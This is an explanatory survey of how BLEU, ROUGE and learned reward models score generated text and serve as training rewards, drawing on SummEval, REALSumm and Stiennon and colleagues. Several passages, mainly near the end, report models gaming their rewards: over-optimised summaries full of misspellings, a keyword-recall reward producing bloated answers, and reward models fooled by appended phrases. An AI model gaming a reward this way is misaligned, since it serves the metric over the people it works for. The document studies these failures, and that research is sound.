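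BLEU is based on precision instead of recall. It combines the precisions for sequences of one to four words and multiplies the result by a penalty for short answers:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

BP is 1 if the candidate is longer than the reference and exp(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise, where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* is the length of the candidate.

Before any training, Chang and colleagues checked how often BLEU agreed with people on 889 pairs of chatbot answers for which a user had picked the better one. Strong language models wrote the references. With five references, BLEU agreed with the users on 74.2% of pairs, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer. ROUGE-L did about as well as BLEU.

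One of their examples shows how shared words can identify the better answer. A user asked for the world population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. The answer with the higher BLEU score matched the reference in both format and fact, with a heading for each language and the figure 6.1 billion.

For training, they used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which works much like the self-critical method. The model writes several answers to each prompt, eight in this case, and training makes an answer more probable if it scores above the group's average. The size of the push is

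A = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

They chose the 5,000 prompts on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores, out of a pool of 50,000. About 45% of the references in the pool came from people and the rest from language models. This table gives average scores on four benchmarks, on which another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged the answers:

| Model | Start | Next-word training on the references | Reward model | BLEU |
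|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 37.7 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 32.1 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

Reinforcement learning with BLEU as the reward came close to using the reward model on two of the three models, and BLEU takes far less compute. Random rewards produced almost no gain on the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so the improvement came from BLEU. But next-word training on the same references, for the same number of steps, worked as well as reinforcement learning with BLEU or better on both Qwen models.

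Two people then compared answers to 120 prompts from two versions of the larger Qwen model, one trained with BLEU and the other with the reward model. They rated the BLEU version's answer better or tied in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases, so the second person preferred the reward model version more often if they called more than 5% of the pairs a tie. Both raters were co-authors of the paper, although they didn't know which model had written which answer. The result still suggests that BLEU training hadn't wrecked the text as ROUGE training did in 2017, because damage that severe would have been obvious.

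After BLEU training, the smaller Qwen model began 52% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the larger one 27%. Fewer than 1% of the references contained the word, so the models weren't copying it to raise their BLEU scores. Chang and colleagues suspect that the training method amplified an existing tendency in the Qwen models, since training with the reward model led to many answers that began with "Sure!". They removed such openings before the human comparison.

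In a separate check of factual claims against web searches, training with BLEU did better than training with the reward model on two of three question sets, and the two nearly tied on the third. The answers still contained many errors. When asked about the oldest living person, the models trained by the three methods gave three different birth dates for the same woman, all wrong.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, got weaker results with BLEU. They trained the same two Qwen models on 10,000 randomly chosen prompts and averaged their scores on five benchmarks. The larger model's average rose from 11.6 to 31.6 with BLEU, 36.3 with next-word training and 37.3 with a reward model. The choice of prompts may explain some of the difference. In a smaller test by Chang and colleagues, BLEU training reached an average of 45.3 on the hardest prompts and 40.7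 on random ones.

### References, starting models and the penalty for drifting

Chang and colleagues credit their success to stronger starting models, high-quality references and better training algorithms. Many projects now also penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. These changes may explain why overlap rewards no longer always ruin the text, but the evidence for each change is uneven.

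The 2017 summariser had one reference per article, a few bullet points from a news website. A good modern reference is a full answer to the user's request, so resembling it is a more sensible goal. But a strong model doesn't always write useful references. Chang and colleagues trained the larger Qwen model on the same 1,000 prompts with references from different sources. References from the original dataset raised its average score from 34.3 to 45.3, and those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised it to 42.4. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the top-ranked model of the group, raised it only to 34.6, while those from the small Llama-3.1-8B raised it to 41.9.

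Length is the likely cause. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens (words or pieces of words), while training cut the model's answers off at 512. BLEU's penalty for short answers would have favoured answers that ran up to the limit, whether or not they needed to be that long.

The starting model matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already produces at least occasionally. If nearly all of its answers are fluent, BLEU is mostly comparing fluent answers, and nonsense like "vote resigned after the minister" is rarely produced and so rarely rewarded. The 2017 summariser was trained almost entirely on news articles and their summaries, whereas language models have trained on far more text before reinforcement learning begins. Chang and colleagues considered Llama-3.1-8B too weak as a starting point, so they first gave it next-word training on all 50,000 prompts.

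The penalty for drifting appears as a second term in the quantity that training tries to raise. Jiang and colleagues write it as

J = E[r(*x*, *y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E[r] is the expected reward, π is the model being trained and π_ref is a fixed reference model, usually a copy of the starting model. KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the average of log(π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)) over the answers that π writes, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose training has raised the probability of a broken phrase from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Each use of the phrase then adds ln 500, or about 6.2, to the logarithm, so it must raise the reward by at least 6.2β to offset the added penalty.

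This penalty does a similar job to the next-word loss of 2017, but it applies to the model's own answers, including strange ones, whereas the next-word loss tests the model only on continuations of text that people wrote. The penalty also pulls the model back towards its starting point rather than towards the references, so how much it helps depends on how good the starting model is.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, used such a penalty with ROUGE-L as the reward, and their models still got worse. They trained two small Qwen models, which could already follow instructions, to write long answers to questions and requests. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. The average rating fell from 3.59 to 3.37 for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 3.21 to 2.62 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The share of the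 smaller model's answers that scored at least 4 fell from 39% to 9%.

Human ratings were more favourable for the larger model. Four of the paper's authors rated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and their rating rose from 3.21 before training to 3.31 after. But the share of repeated word pairs also rose, from 4.7% to 8.6%, and the answers tended to be generic. When asked to sort a list of AI technologies into categories, the model instead gave a stock definition of each one.

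The reward rose by only about 0.05 during training, whereas in the 2017 failure ROUGE rose a lot and readability collapsed. Li and colleagues suggest that ROUGE-L gave too weak a signal because it scored good and bad answers almost the same. GRPO may have made this worse because it divides differences in reward by the group's standard deviation. When all the answers score nearly the same, tiny and possibly meaningless differences in ROUGE still produce full-sized updates to the model.

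The references were probably also worse than what the models could already write, so rewarding the models for resembling them was unlikely to help. Many came from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and Li and colleagues note that some of those answers are poor or wrong. Next-word training on the same references lowered GPT-4's rating of the larger model even further, to 2.59.

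Some researchers avoid broken sentences by limiting what the summariser can write. *LexLattice* (2026) describes a summariser that selects whole paragraphs from a document, puts them in their original order and cuts the text off at a word limit. After ordinary training, a second stage trains it on the average of three ROUGE F1 scores. Training on ROUGE can still lead it to choose the wrong paragraphs, but can't make the sentences ungrammatical, except where the text is cut off. Other researchers keep the penalty but drop ROUGE from the reward. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) combines a score for matching topics with one for length.

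Jiang and colleagues' own reward also counts words from a reference, but only the important ones. A language model picks keywords for each main point, about 15% of the reference in total. The reward for a point is the length of the longest sequence of keywords that the answer and the reference share in the same order, divided by the number of keyword occurrences in whichever text has more. A second reward covers style, including length and formatting. Trained with both rewards, the smaller Qwen model averaged 31.1, compared with 23.8 when trained with BLEU and 28.8 with a reward model.

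They then replaced the keyword formula with the plain share of keywords that appear anywhere in the answer, a form of recall that does not penalise extra words. They kept the references, the starting model and the rest of the training setup the same. The average fell from 31.1 to 17.8 because the model learned to write extremely long answers that included more of the keywords.

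## How well ROUGE agrees with people on neural and language-model summaries

ROUGE's reputation for agreeing with human judgement comes from the mostly extractive summaries of DUC and TAC. In 2019 and 2020, several studies tested whether it still agreed with people about neural summaries. They used CNN and Daily Mail articles, each with a single bullet-point reference summary.

### Crowd workers and experts

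Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, collected summaries of 100 articles from 13 neural systems, three of them extractive. Five workers on Mechanical Turk rated each summary on four qualities, which later studies also used:

- *Relevance*: whether the summary picks out the important content of the article.
- *Consistency*: whether its statements agree with the article.
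- *Fluency*: whether the individual sentences are well written.
- *Coherence*: whether the sentences fit together as a whole.

Across individual summaries, the Pearson correlation between ROUGE and the ratings was at most 0.08 for any of the four. For the extractive systems alone, it reached 0.17. Comparing rankings of the systems instead of raw scores gave a Kendall's tau of about 0.3, so roughly 65% of pairs had the same order under ROUGE as under the workers' ratings.

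When Kryściński and colleagues raised the number of reference summaries per article from one to ten, most of the Pearson correlations between ROUGE and human ratings fell, even though a good summary then had more chances to match a reference. For the extractive systems, the correlation between ROUGE-1 and relevance fell from 0.14 to 0.06.

People don't agree on what matters in an article, so a single reference summary records one person's choice among many reasonable ones. In a separate test, five people summarised each of 100 articles and highlighted the sentences they had relied on. The articles averaged about 17 sentences, and at least three of the five people agreed on only 0.6 sentences per article. When the summary had to answer three given questions, that number rose to 1.4.

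Kryściński and colleagues also checked 200 summaries from systems that write their own text and found factual errors in 60. In one article, a teacher named Brady Olson tackled a student who had opened fire at a school, but the summary said that Olson had opened fire. Mixing up the two people changes very few words, so it lowers the ROUGE score very little.

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) repeated the exercise with 16 systems and 100 articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5. The experts had all written about summarisation, but their first ratings agreed at only 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then reviewed the summaries on which they differed by more than two points, this time seeing each other's scores, and agreement rose to 0.71. The experts' average ratings had almost no correlation with the crowd workers'.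 For a summary containing the phrase "camera camera camera", the experts gave low marks for fluency and full marks for consistency, while the crowd workers gave middling scores for everything.

This casts doubt on the 2019 correlations, because those ratings also came from Mechanical Turk workers. If the ratings were mostly noise, no metric could have matched them. With the expert ratings and 11 references per article, Fabbri and colleagues found these system-level values of Kendall's tau:

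| Score | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

ROUGE-1 therefore agreed with the experts on about 71% of pairs of systems for relevance and 63% for coherence. ROUGE-L, which Paulus and colleagues had used as a reward, agreed with them least of the three measures on every quality. For coherence, it agreed on 54% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

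The fairly high figures for consistency are odd because ROUGE is calculated without the article. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that most of these systems copied long phrases, which keeps a summary accurate and also tends to produce word sequences that match the reference summaries. A simple measure of the length of copied passages had a tau of 0.65 with consistency, higher than ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-2. If copying explains the agreement, the agreement could disappear for systems that rephrase more.

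### Resembling the reference

The *SummEval* paper also lists the average scores of each system, which show what the correlations mean in practice. These are some of them, with ROUGE out of 100 and the expert ratings out of 5:

| Summaries | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 39.94 | 36.06 | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
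| ROUGESal | 40.16 | 36.79 | 3.44 | 4.82 | 4.86 | 3.83 |
| Bottom-Up | 41.24 | 38.15 | 2.73 | 4.25 | 4.42 | 3.38 |
| Fast-abs-rl | 40.57 | 38.06 | 2.38 | 4.67 | 4.50 | 3.52 |
| Improve-abs | 39.85 | 37.30 | 2.28 | 3.27 | 3.65 | 3.15 |
| Reference summaries | – | – | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 3.77 |

Bottom-Up, Fast-abs-rl and Improve-abs had the lowest coherence ratings in the study. Yet all three had higher average ROUGE-L scores than the first three sentences of the article, which the experts rated higher on every quality.

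Two of these three systems were trained with reinforcement learning. Fast-abs-rl used ROUGE-L as a reward for the part that picks sentences, and Improve-abs, from 2018, extended Paulus and colleagues' summariser with a reward for novelty. That fits the earlier evidence that training on ROUGE can damage a summary. But Bottom-Up did badly without such a reward, and ROUGESal, which combined ROUGE with two other rewards, did reasonably well.

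The last row of the table may matter more, because it shows that the experts rated the reference summaries below the first three sentences of each article on all four qualities. The references are bullet points joined together, which makes them disjointed, and some contain advertising, such as an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news. A system that raises its ROUGE score on these articles is learning to write like summaries that the experts did not rate very highly.

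ROUGE agreed with people much better in a study that asked them only about the content of the reference. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) tested 25 neural systems, 11 of them extractive, on 100 articles ranging from easy to hard to summarise. Using a simplified version of the Pyramid method, they had four crowd workers mark which of the reference's facts, about ten per article, each summary conveyed. They then removed the least reliable worker for each article and took a majority vote. The ratings are called REALSumm.

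One reference summary describes Bayern Munich's 6–1 win over Porto. A summary by the neural system BART conveyed 7 of the reference's 13 facts, including the score, but left out that Bayern had reached the semi-finals. It also named the stadium, but got no credit for this because the reference doesn't mention the stadium.

ROUGE-2 agreed with these ratings better than seven other metrics did, including several newer ones that use neural networks to compare meanings. MoverScore and JS-2, which had done best on the TAC data, had correlations of only about 0.1 for the extractive systems. ROUGE was also the best choice for comparing individual summaries. Deutsch and colleagues reanalysed both collections and found that ROUGE's system-level tau was 0.73 on REALSumm and 0.45 on SummEval's relevance ratings, which means it put about 87% and 73% of pairs of systems in the right order.

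The difference probably comes from what the annotators were asked to do. The REALSumm workers checked each summary against the reference, which is a careful version of what ROUGE does. The SummEval experts had the article, so they could reward important content that the reference left out. A simulated user has to stand in for someone judging a summary on its merits, so the lower figure is the better guide.

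### Comparing good summaries with each other

Both collections mix strong and weak systems. Bhandari and colleagues explain that most of the TAC summaries with human ratings were worse than what modern systems produce. In 2019 Maxime Peyrard found that the usual metrics largely agreed with one another when ranking summaries of that quality, but disagreed strongly about high-scoring ones.

If two metrics rank good summaries differently, at least one must rank some of them wrongly. Peyrard's comparison couldn't show which metric was wrong because there were too few human ratings of good summaries, and Fabbri and colleagues note that the paper called for more of them. The disagreement is worrying for anyone who trains a summariser on a metric, because training pushes the output towards high scores, where the choice of metric makes the most difference.

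Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) replied in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*. They repeated the experiments and found that metrics disagree within any narrow range of scores, low as well as high. They suspect this is because summaries with similar scores are alike and therefore hard to rank.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose two metrics each measure true quality plus an independent error. If *q* is the spread (standard deviation) of quality among the summaries and *e* is the spread of the errors, the correlation between the metrics is

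r = *q*² ÷ (*q*² + *e*²)

With *q* = 10 and *e* = 5, the correlation is 100/125 = 0.80. For a group of summaries whose quality varies less, with *q* = 2 and the same *e*, it drops to 4/29 = 0.14. The drop comes entirely from the smaller variation in quality, since the metrics are as accurate as before.

The reply removes one reason to think that metrics fail specifically on the best summaries. It is less reassuring for someone training a system, because reinforcement learning compares several attempts by the same model at the same article. These attempts are often close in quality, which makes them hard to rank with a metric throughout training.

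The REALSumm ratings gave mixed results. When Bhandari and colleagues pooled extractive systems with those that write their own text and kept only the few that people rated highest, every metric's correlation with human ratings fell, and some correlations became negative. But among just the systems that write their own text, ROUGE-2 stayed highly correlated however small the group. Bhandari and colleagues did not test these results for significance because the groups were so small.

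### A difference of half a point

Deutsch and colleagues studied the same problem by starting from how researchers use ROUGE in practice. They estimated, in two steps, that its correlation with human judgement is near zero for typical differences between systems.

Researchers publish ROUGE scores averaged over the full CNN and Daily Mail test set of 11,490 articles. But the studies that checked ROUGE against human judgement had calculated it on only the 100 articles that people had rated, so they tested a noisier score than the published one. Deutsch and colleagues first recalculated ROUGE on the full test set, keeping the same human ratings. This removed about 99% of the variance in the ROUGE scores.

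Before the full test set was used, the 95% confidence interval for ROUGE-2 on SummEval ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so the true correlation could have been anything from nonexistent to very strong. Using the full test set shrank the intervals for the metrics studied by an average of 51% on SummEval and 16% on REALSumm. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the human ratings. If people rated two different random samples of 100 articles, Kendall's tau between the two system rankings would be only 0.80 to 0.85, meaning that up to a tenth of the pairs of systems would swap order.

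In a survey of 23 papers from 2020 and 2021, 12 reported a gain of less than half a point of ROUGE-1 over the next-best system, and the largest gain was 1.28. The test collections, however, include systems that differ by five points or more. Deutsch and colleagues therefore recalculated tau using only pairs of systems within half a point of each other. It fell from 0.45 to 0.08 on SummEval and from 0.73 to 0 on REALSumm.

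SummEval's 16 systems make 120 pairs, and about a fifth of them were this close. A tau of 0.08 on 24 pairs means that ROUGE ordered about 13 correctly and 11 incorrectly.

Deutsch and colleagues call these their best estimates and warn that they rest on few pairs. There may also be too few human ratings to tell which of two similar systems is better. If the human ranking of the close pairs is largely chance, even a perfect metric would score near zero. The result therefore leaves open whether ROUGE can detect small improvements, but it does mean there was no good evidence that readers would notice a typical published gain.

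### Summaries better than their references

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, found a more serious failure. They compared summarisers trained on large collections of news summaries with GPT-3, a general language model from OpenAI that received only a description of the task. People overwhelmingly preferred GPT-3's summaries, although these scored lower on ROUGE. Goyal and colleagues collected about 1,000 human preference judgements, some of them for summaries about a given keyword, and concluded that automatic metrics, with or without references, could not reliably evaluate GPT-3's summaries.

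This was a turning point because readers clearly preferred GPT-3's summaries, but ROUGE scored the trained summarisers higher. The trained summarisers probably scored higher because they had learned to imitate the references, including their style and typical length, while GPT-3 had no such training.

Better references can reduce the problem. Oliva and colleagues describe a 2024 study of GPT-3 summaries in which Tianyi Zhang and colleagues replaced the original references with summaries by freelance writers. ROUGE-L then correlated more strongly with ratings of faithfulness to the article.

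*References Matter* measured how unusual the original references are. It treated the CNN and Daily Mail references as if a system had written them, and scored them against ten summaries of the same articles written by crowd workers. On the word-overlap scores, the references did worse than every system, including four recent language models, in all but one case.

They also collected new ratings for 48 English documents from 12 genres. Each document had five human summaries and one from each of four language models, all a single sentence long. Three master's students in computational linguistics rated the summaries without knowing their source. Claude 3.5, the best of the models, beat the human average on coherence, fluency and relevance and matched it on consistency.

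ROUGE correlated weakly or not at all with the ratings of individual summaries, and less than it did on the SummEval summaries, which came from systems from 2017 to 2019. GPT-4o had the highest ROUGE-1 of the four models, at 47.0, but the lowest ratings for coherence and relevance. However, all four models were good, with average relevance ratings between 4.07 and 4.26, so the narrow range of quality may explain part of the weak correlation, as in the calculation above. Four systems are too few to say much about system-level agreement.

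Using more references steadily improved the correlations for individual summaries on SummEval. This contradicts the 2019 finding, even though the ten extra references came from that study. A likely reason is that SummEval's ratings came from experts. On the language models' summaries, extra references made no difference or slightly lowered the correlation. Extra references did make the ranking of systems more stable. When ROUGE-1 ranked SummEval's 16 older systems using one reference per article, the rankings from two different choices of reference had an average tau of 0.48 with each other, so about one pair of systems in four swapped places. In *References Matter*, averaging over several references gave steadier rankings than taking the best match.

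### Stock phrases in medical reviews

ROUGE can also fail to match people's judgements when they judge a summary only by its agreement with the reference. Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*, studied six systems that summarise the findings of several medical studies. The references were the conclusions of published reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence.

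Annotators with biomedical training checked 597 summaries for fluency and for agreement with the reference on subject matter (the patients, the treatment and the outcome measured), direction of the effect and strength of the claim. ROUGE had almost no correlation with any of these four measures (−0.035 to 0.007).

Five raters also made 452 comparisons, each time picking the summary that more accurately reflected the reference, or neither. Here is how their combined ranking compares with ROUGE's:

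| System | Raters | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|
| ITTC-1 | 1 | 5 |
| ITTC-2 | 2 | 1 |
| BART-large | 3 | 3 |
| LED-base-16k | 4 | 4 |
| BART (baseline) | 5 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 6 | 2 |

The two rankings agree on 8 of the 15 pairs, about as many as expected by chance. ROUGE agrees with the ranking by subject matter on even fewer, 4 of 15.

The systems relied heavily on stock phrases. Some seven-word sequences appeared in up to 70% of the generated summaries, far more often than in the references. A phrase like "there is insufficient evidence to support the use" can match a reference whatever the treatment is. The summary's accuracy depends on a few other words, such as the name of the drug or a "not", and ROUGE gives those no extra weight.

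Wang and colleagues also tried a measure that counts only matching mentions of patients, treatments and outcomes. It correlated at 0.36 with the annotators' judgement of the subject matter. So overlap can be informative if the measure counts the right words, which is also why Jiang and colleagues restricted their reward to keywords.

The ranking itself is uncertain. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the raters' choices, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 with the original. The raters also seemed to differ, some favouring fluency and others the direction of the effect. The near-zero correlations are firmer evidence because they rest on about 600 summaries.

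*Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026) reviews research on using language models to describe computer code in plain English. Most of the studies also relied on overlap scores, which may not capture whether a description has the right meaning.

### The case for keeping ROUGE

The main argument for ROUGE is still practical. *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation* (2021) describes automatic metrics as less reliable than human evaluation but faster, cheaper and more reproducible. SummEval needed 12,800 sets of ratings to cover 100 articles, while a computer can score every system on the full test set.

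Human ratings are a poor standard if researchers collect them carelessly. The SummEval experts needed a second round to reach acceptable agreement, and the crowd workers' ratings barely correlated with theirs. Some of the low correlations in this section must therefore be due to unreliable ratings. A team that replaced ROUGE with a few cheap ratings per summary could easily get a less reliable measure.

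ROUGE also works when the differences between systems are large. In the analysis by Deutsch and colleagues, the metrics ranked systems almost perfectly when the systems' scores were far apart. Oliva and colleagues cite a 2017 study of other text-generation tasks that found word-overlap metrics better at spotting poor systems than at separating average from good ones. In SummEval, large pretrained models scored highest on most metrics, and the experts also rated models such as BART and Pegasus among the best. Deutsch and colleagues expect that steady gains in ROUGE over several years reflect better summaries, even if many individual gains are not real.

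That makes ROUGE useful for catching a broken summariser or tracking broad progress among systems of a similar kind. The systems have to be similar because a large gap in ROUGE can also come from a difference in style, as it did with GPT-3. A large gap can also mislead when ROUGE is the training target, as it did with the ROUGE-only model of Paulus and colleagues.

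## Replacing ROUGE with a reward learned from people

APRIL learned its reward from choices between summaries, but in most of its experiments ROUGE scores determined those choices. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), who included all three APRIL authors, trained a reward on human ratings instead. They then used it to train summarisers and asked people to judge the results.

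### Learning from 2,500 ratings

The ratings came from a 2018 study by Arun Chaganty and colleagues. It covered 500 CNN and Daily Mail articles, each with a human reference summary and summaries from four neural systems. Five crowd workers scored each summary's overall quality from −1 to 1, and Böhm and colleagues used the average.

They called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and among the top two for its article, and they applied the same rule to each metric's rescaled scores. Only 39% of the summaries that were good by ROUGE-1 were also good by people's ratings. This matters because training depends mainly on identifying the best summaries.

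The learned reward needs no reference summary. BERT turns the article and the summary into lists of numbers, and a small neural network turns those into a score R. Böhm and colleagues trained the network in two ways. *Regression* makes R as close as possible to the ratings themselves, by minimising the average of

(human rating − R)²

The other way is to learn from *preferences*. Five summaries of an article make ten pairs, and the ratings show which summary in each pair people liked better. The network then learns scores that make those preferences probable under the Bradley–Terry model. Only the gap between two scores counts here, so the network doesn't have to work out whether an article's summaries are all rather good or all rather bad. This table shows how well each score matched ratings that the network had not seen in training:

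| Score | Uses a reference | Rank correlation with ratings | Share of its "good" summaries that people rated good |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Yes | .290 | 39% |
| ROUGE-2 | Yes | .259 | 41% |
| ROUGE-L | Yes | .274 | 39% |
| ROUGE-SU4 | Yes | .282 | 40% |
| BERT similarity to the reference | Yes | .312 | 44% |
| Learned from preferences, without BERT | No | .318 | 48% |
| Learned by regression, with BERT | No | .487 | 54% |
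| Learned from preferences, with BERT | No | .505 | 56% |

The large improvement over ROUGE came from combining BERT with human ratings. Using BERT alone to compare a summary with the reference was barely better than ROUGE, and so was a reward learned from the ratings with an older text encoder. Even the best reward was wrong on 44% of the summaries it rated as good. The test summaries also came from the same four systems as the training summaries, so the reward may have learned partly to recognise each system's style.

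### The same summariser with two rewards

Böhm and colleagues used the learned reward to train NeuralTD, the neural version of APRIL's sentence-selecting summariser. Five people rated its summaries of 30 articles on a scale of 1 to 3, along with those of Refresh and ExtAbsRL, two systems that had used ROUGE as their reward. NeuralTD averaged 2.52, Refresh 2.27 and ExtAbsRL 1.66. Their published ROUGE-1 scores are in the opposite order, at 39.6, 40.0 and 41.5.

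The systems in this comparison differ in more than their reward. NeuralTD also received a bonus for each of the article's first three sentences it selected, and Böhm and colleagues set the size of the bonus by looking at summaries. The *SummEval* experts' ratings showed that the first three sentences make a strong summary of these articles, so the bonus may explain some of NeuralTD's lead.

A second experiment was cleaner. ExtAbsRL, which appears in *SummEval* as Fast-abs-rl, has one part that selects sentences and another that rewrites them. Böhm and colleagues trained the selecting part once with its original ROUGE reward and once with the learned one, and left the rewriting part alone. Three people rated the two versions on 20 articles:

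| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average rating | Articles on which it was rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 17.8 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% |
| Learned | 39.2 | 17.4 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% |

The version trained on ROUGE scored higher on all three ROUGE metrics, but readers clearly preferred the version trained on the learned reward. Twenty articles is a small sample, but a preference this strong would be unlikely if the two versions were equally good. Six of the ROUGE version's 20 summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two of the learned-reward version's.

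The learned reward couldn't correct errors in the rewriting. One article reported that after the boxer Floyd Mayweather was late for a workout, his opponent, Manny Pacquiao, promised to be on time. The summary attributed the promise to Mayweather.

### Sixty-five thousand comparisons

At OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues took the same idea much further in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They collected 64,832 human comparisons and trained language models with up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The references were short summaries written by the people who wrote the posts.

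Stiennon and colleagues hired labellers, trained them and kept checking their work. Before reading a post, labellers wrote down what each of two summaries seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. They then read the post and used a nine-point scale to mark which summary was better and how confident they were. In one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

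The reward model started as a copy of a summariser that had learned from the references. Stiennon and colleagues changed its output from the next word to a single number, r(*x*, *y*), for a post *x* and summary *y*. They then trained it to reduce

loss = −E[log σ(r(*x*, *y*_better) − r(*x*, *y*_worse))]

where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)), as in the Bradley–Terry model, and E is the average over all comparisons. If the reward model scores the preferred summary 1 point higher, it gives the labeller's choice a probability of 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it has them the wrong way round by 1 point, the loss is 1.31.

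Finally, they trained the summariser with reinforcement learning to raise this reward, minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty for moving away from its starting point. The penalty here is meant to keep the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on.

Labellers preferred the resulting summaries to the human references. The 1.3-billion-parameter model won 61% of these comparisons, while a model ten times its size, trained only on the references, won 43%. Some of the advantage came from the models learning to write longer summaries. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time.

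### ROUGE falls to a coin toss

Stiennon and colleagues then measured how often each of several scores was higher for whichever of two summaries a labeller preferred. Both summaries came from the same model and described the same post, as in the pairs a reinforcement learning system has to compare. The models called "supervised" had learned only from the reference summaries.

| Model that wrote both summaries | ROUGE | Longer summary | Reward model | Another labeller |
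|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1.3 billion parameters | 57.7% | 54.4% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| Supervised, 6.7 billion | 56.9% | 56.9% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| Human feedback, 6.7 billion | 49.9% | 55.8% | 62.3% | 60.4% |

ROUGE predicted the labellers' preferences only weakly among the supervised models' summaries, and no better than chance among the better model's. Always choosing the longer summary would have matched the labellers more often than ROUGE did. A simulated user with ROUGE as its utility would therefore have given the better model answers that were random with respect to these labellers' preferences.

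Part of the fall probably came from the better model's summaries being harder to compare, since agreement between labellers also dropped by about ten points. But people and the reward model still agreed well above chance, so there were real differences that ROUGE missed. The reward model's small lead over the second labeller doesn't show that it was better than a person, because the labeller figure has a standard error of almost six points.

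The reward model also worked on news summaries. Without any training on news, it agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, compared with 55.2% for ROUGE. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the largest reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time, although such a swap barely changes the ROUGE score.

### Picking the best of 2,048

Agreement rates show how well a score matches human judgement on summaries that a model happens to write. Stiennon and colleagues used *best-of-N* to test what happens when a system seeks high scores. The supervised model writes N summaries of a post, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Increasing N optimises the score more strongly without further training. The method uses only the order of the scores, so it allows a fair comparison between ROUGE and a reward model whose scores are on a different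 scale.

The distance from ordinary outputs has an exact formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

It is 1.2 for N = 8, 3.2 for N = 64 and 6.6 for N = 2,048, the largest number they tried. Once N is large, each doubling adds only about 0.7, so best-of-N is a mild form of optimisation even when it discards thousands of summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues plotted how much people liked the summary selected from N candidates as N grew. When they selected with ROUGE, quality peaked early and then declined. When they selected with a reward model, quality peaked later and substantially higher. This was true of all three reward models they tested, including an earlier one trained on about three-quarters of the data.

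ROUGE did worse than the reward models even though it had more information. It scored each summary against the human reference for that post, while the reward models had only the post to go on. Relying on the reference also limits ROUGE, because a copy of the reference gets the highest possible score, and labellers already preferred the human-feedback models' summaries to the references.

### Too much of a learned reward

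Optimising too hard against the learned reward also made summaries worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers against an earlier version of the reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and had labellers compare the results with the references. With light training, people liked the summaries better. With more, their preference fell, although the reward model predicted that it would keep rising. Eventually, people tended to like summaries less the higher the reward model scored them.

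The extreme summariser had a KL divergence of about 250 from its starting point, whereas the final models had 14 and 18. For a post by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, the over-optimised summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The summaries of other posts have the same misspellings, strings of question marks and phrase "negatively effecting", and many end with a plea for help changing a policy, which they describe with swear words. A reader can still tell roughly what each post was about.

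These summaries fail differently from those Paulus and colleagues got by training on ROUGE, which broke off into stray common words. Stiennon and colleagues don't explain why the reward model scored this style highly, but their other tests found weaknesses that training could exploit. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, while the largest reward model scored it higher at most 66% of the time. That model also scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58% of the time. The smaller model gave summaries higher scores with "What should I do?" on the end, even on a forum where nobody was asking for advice.

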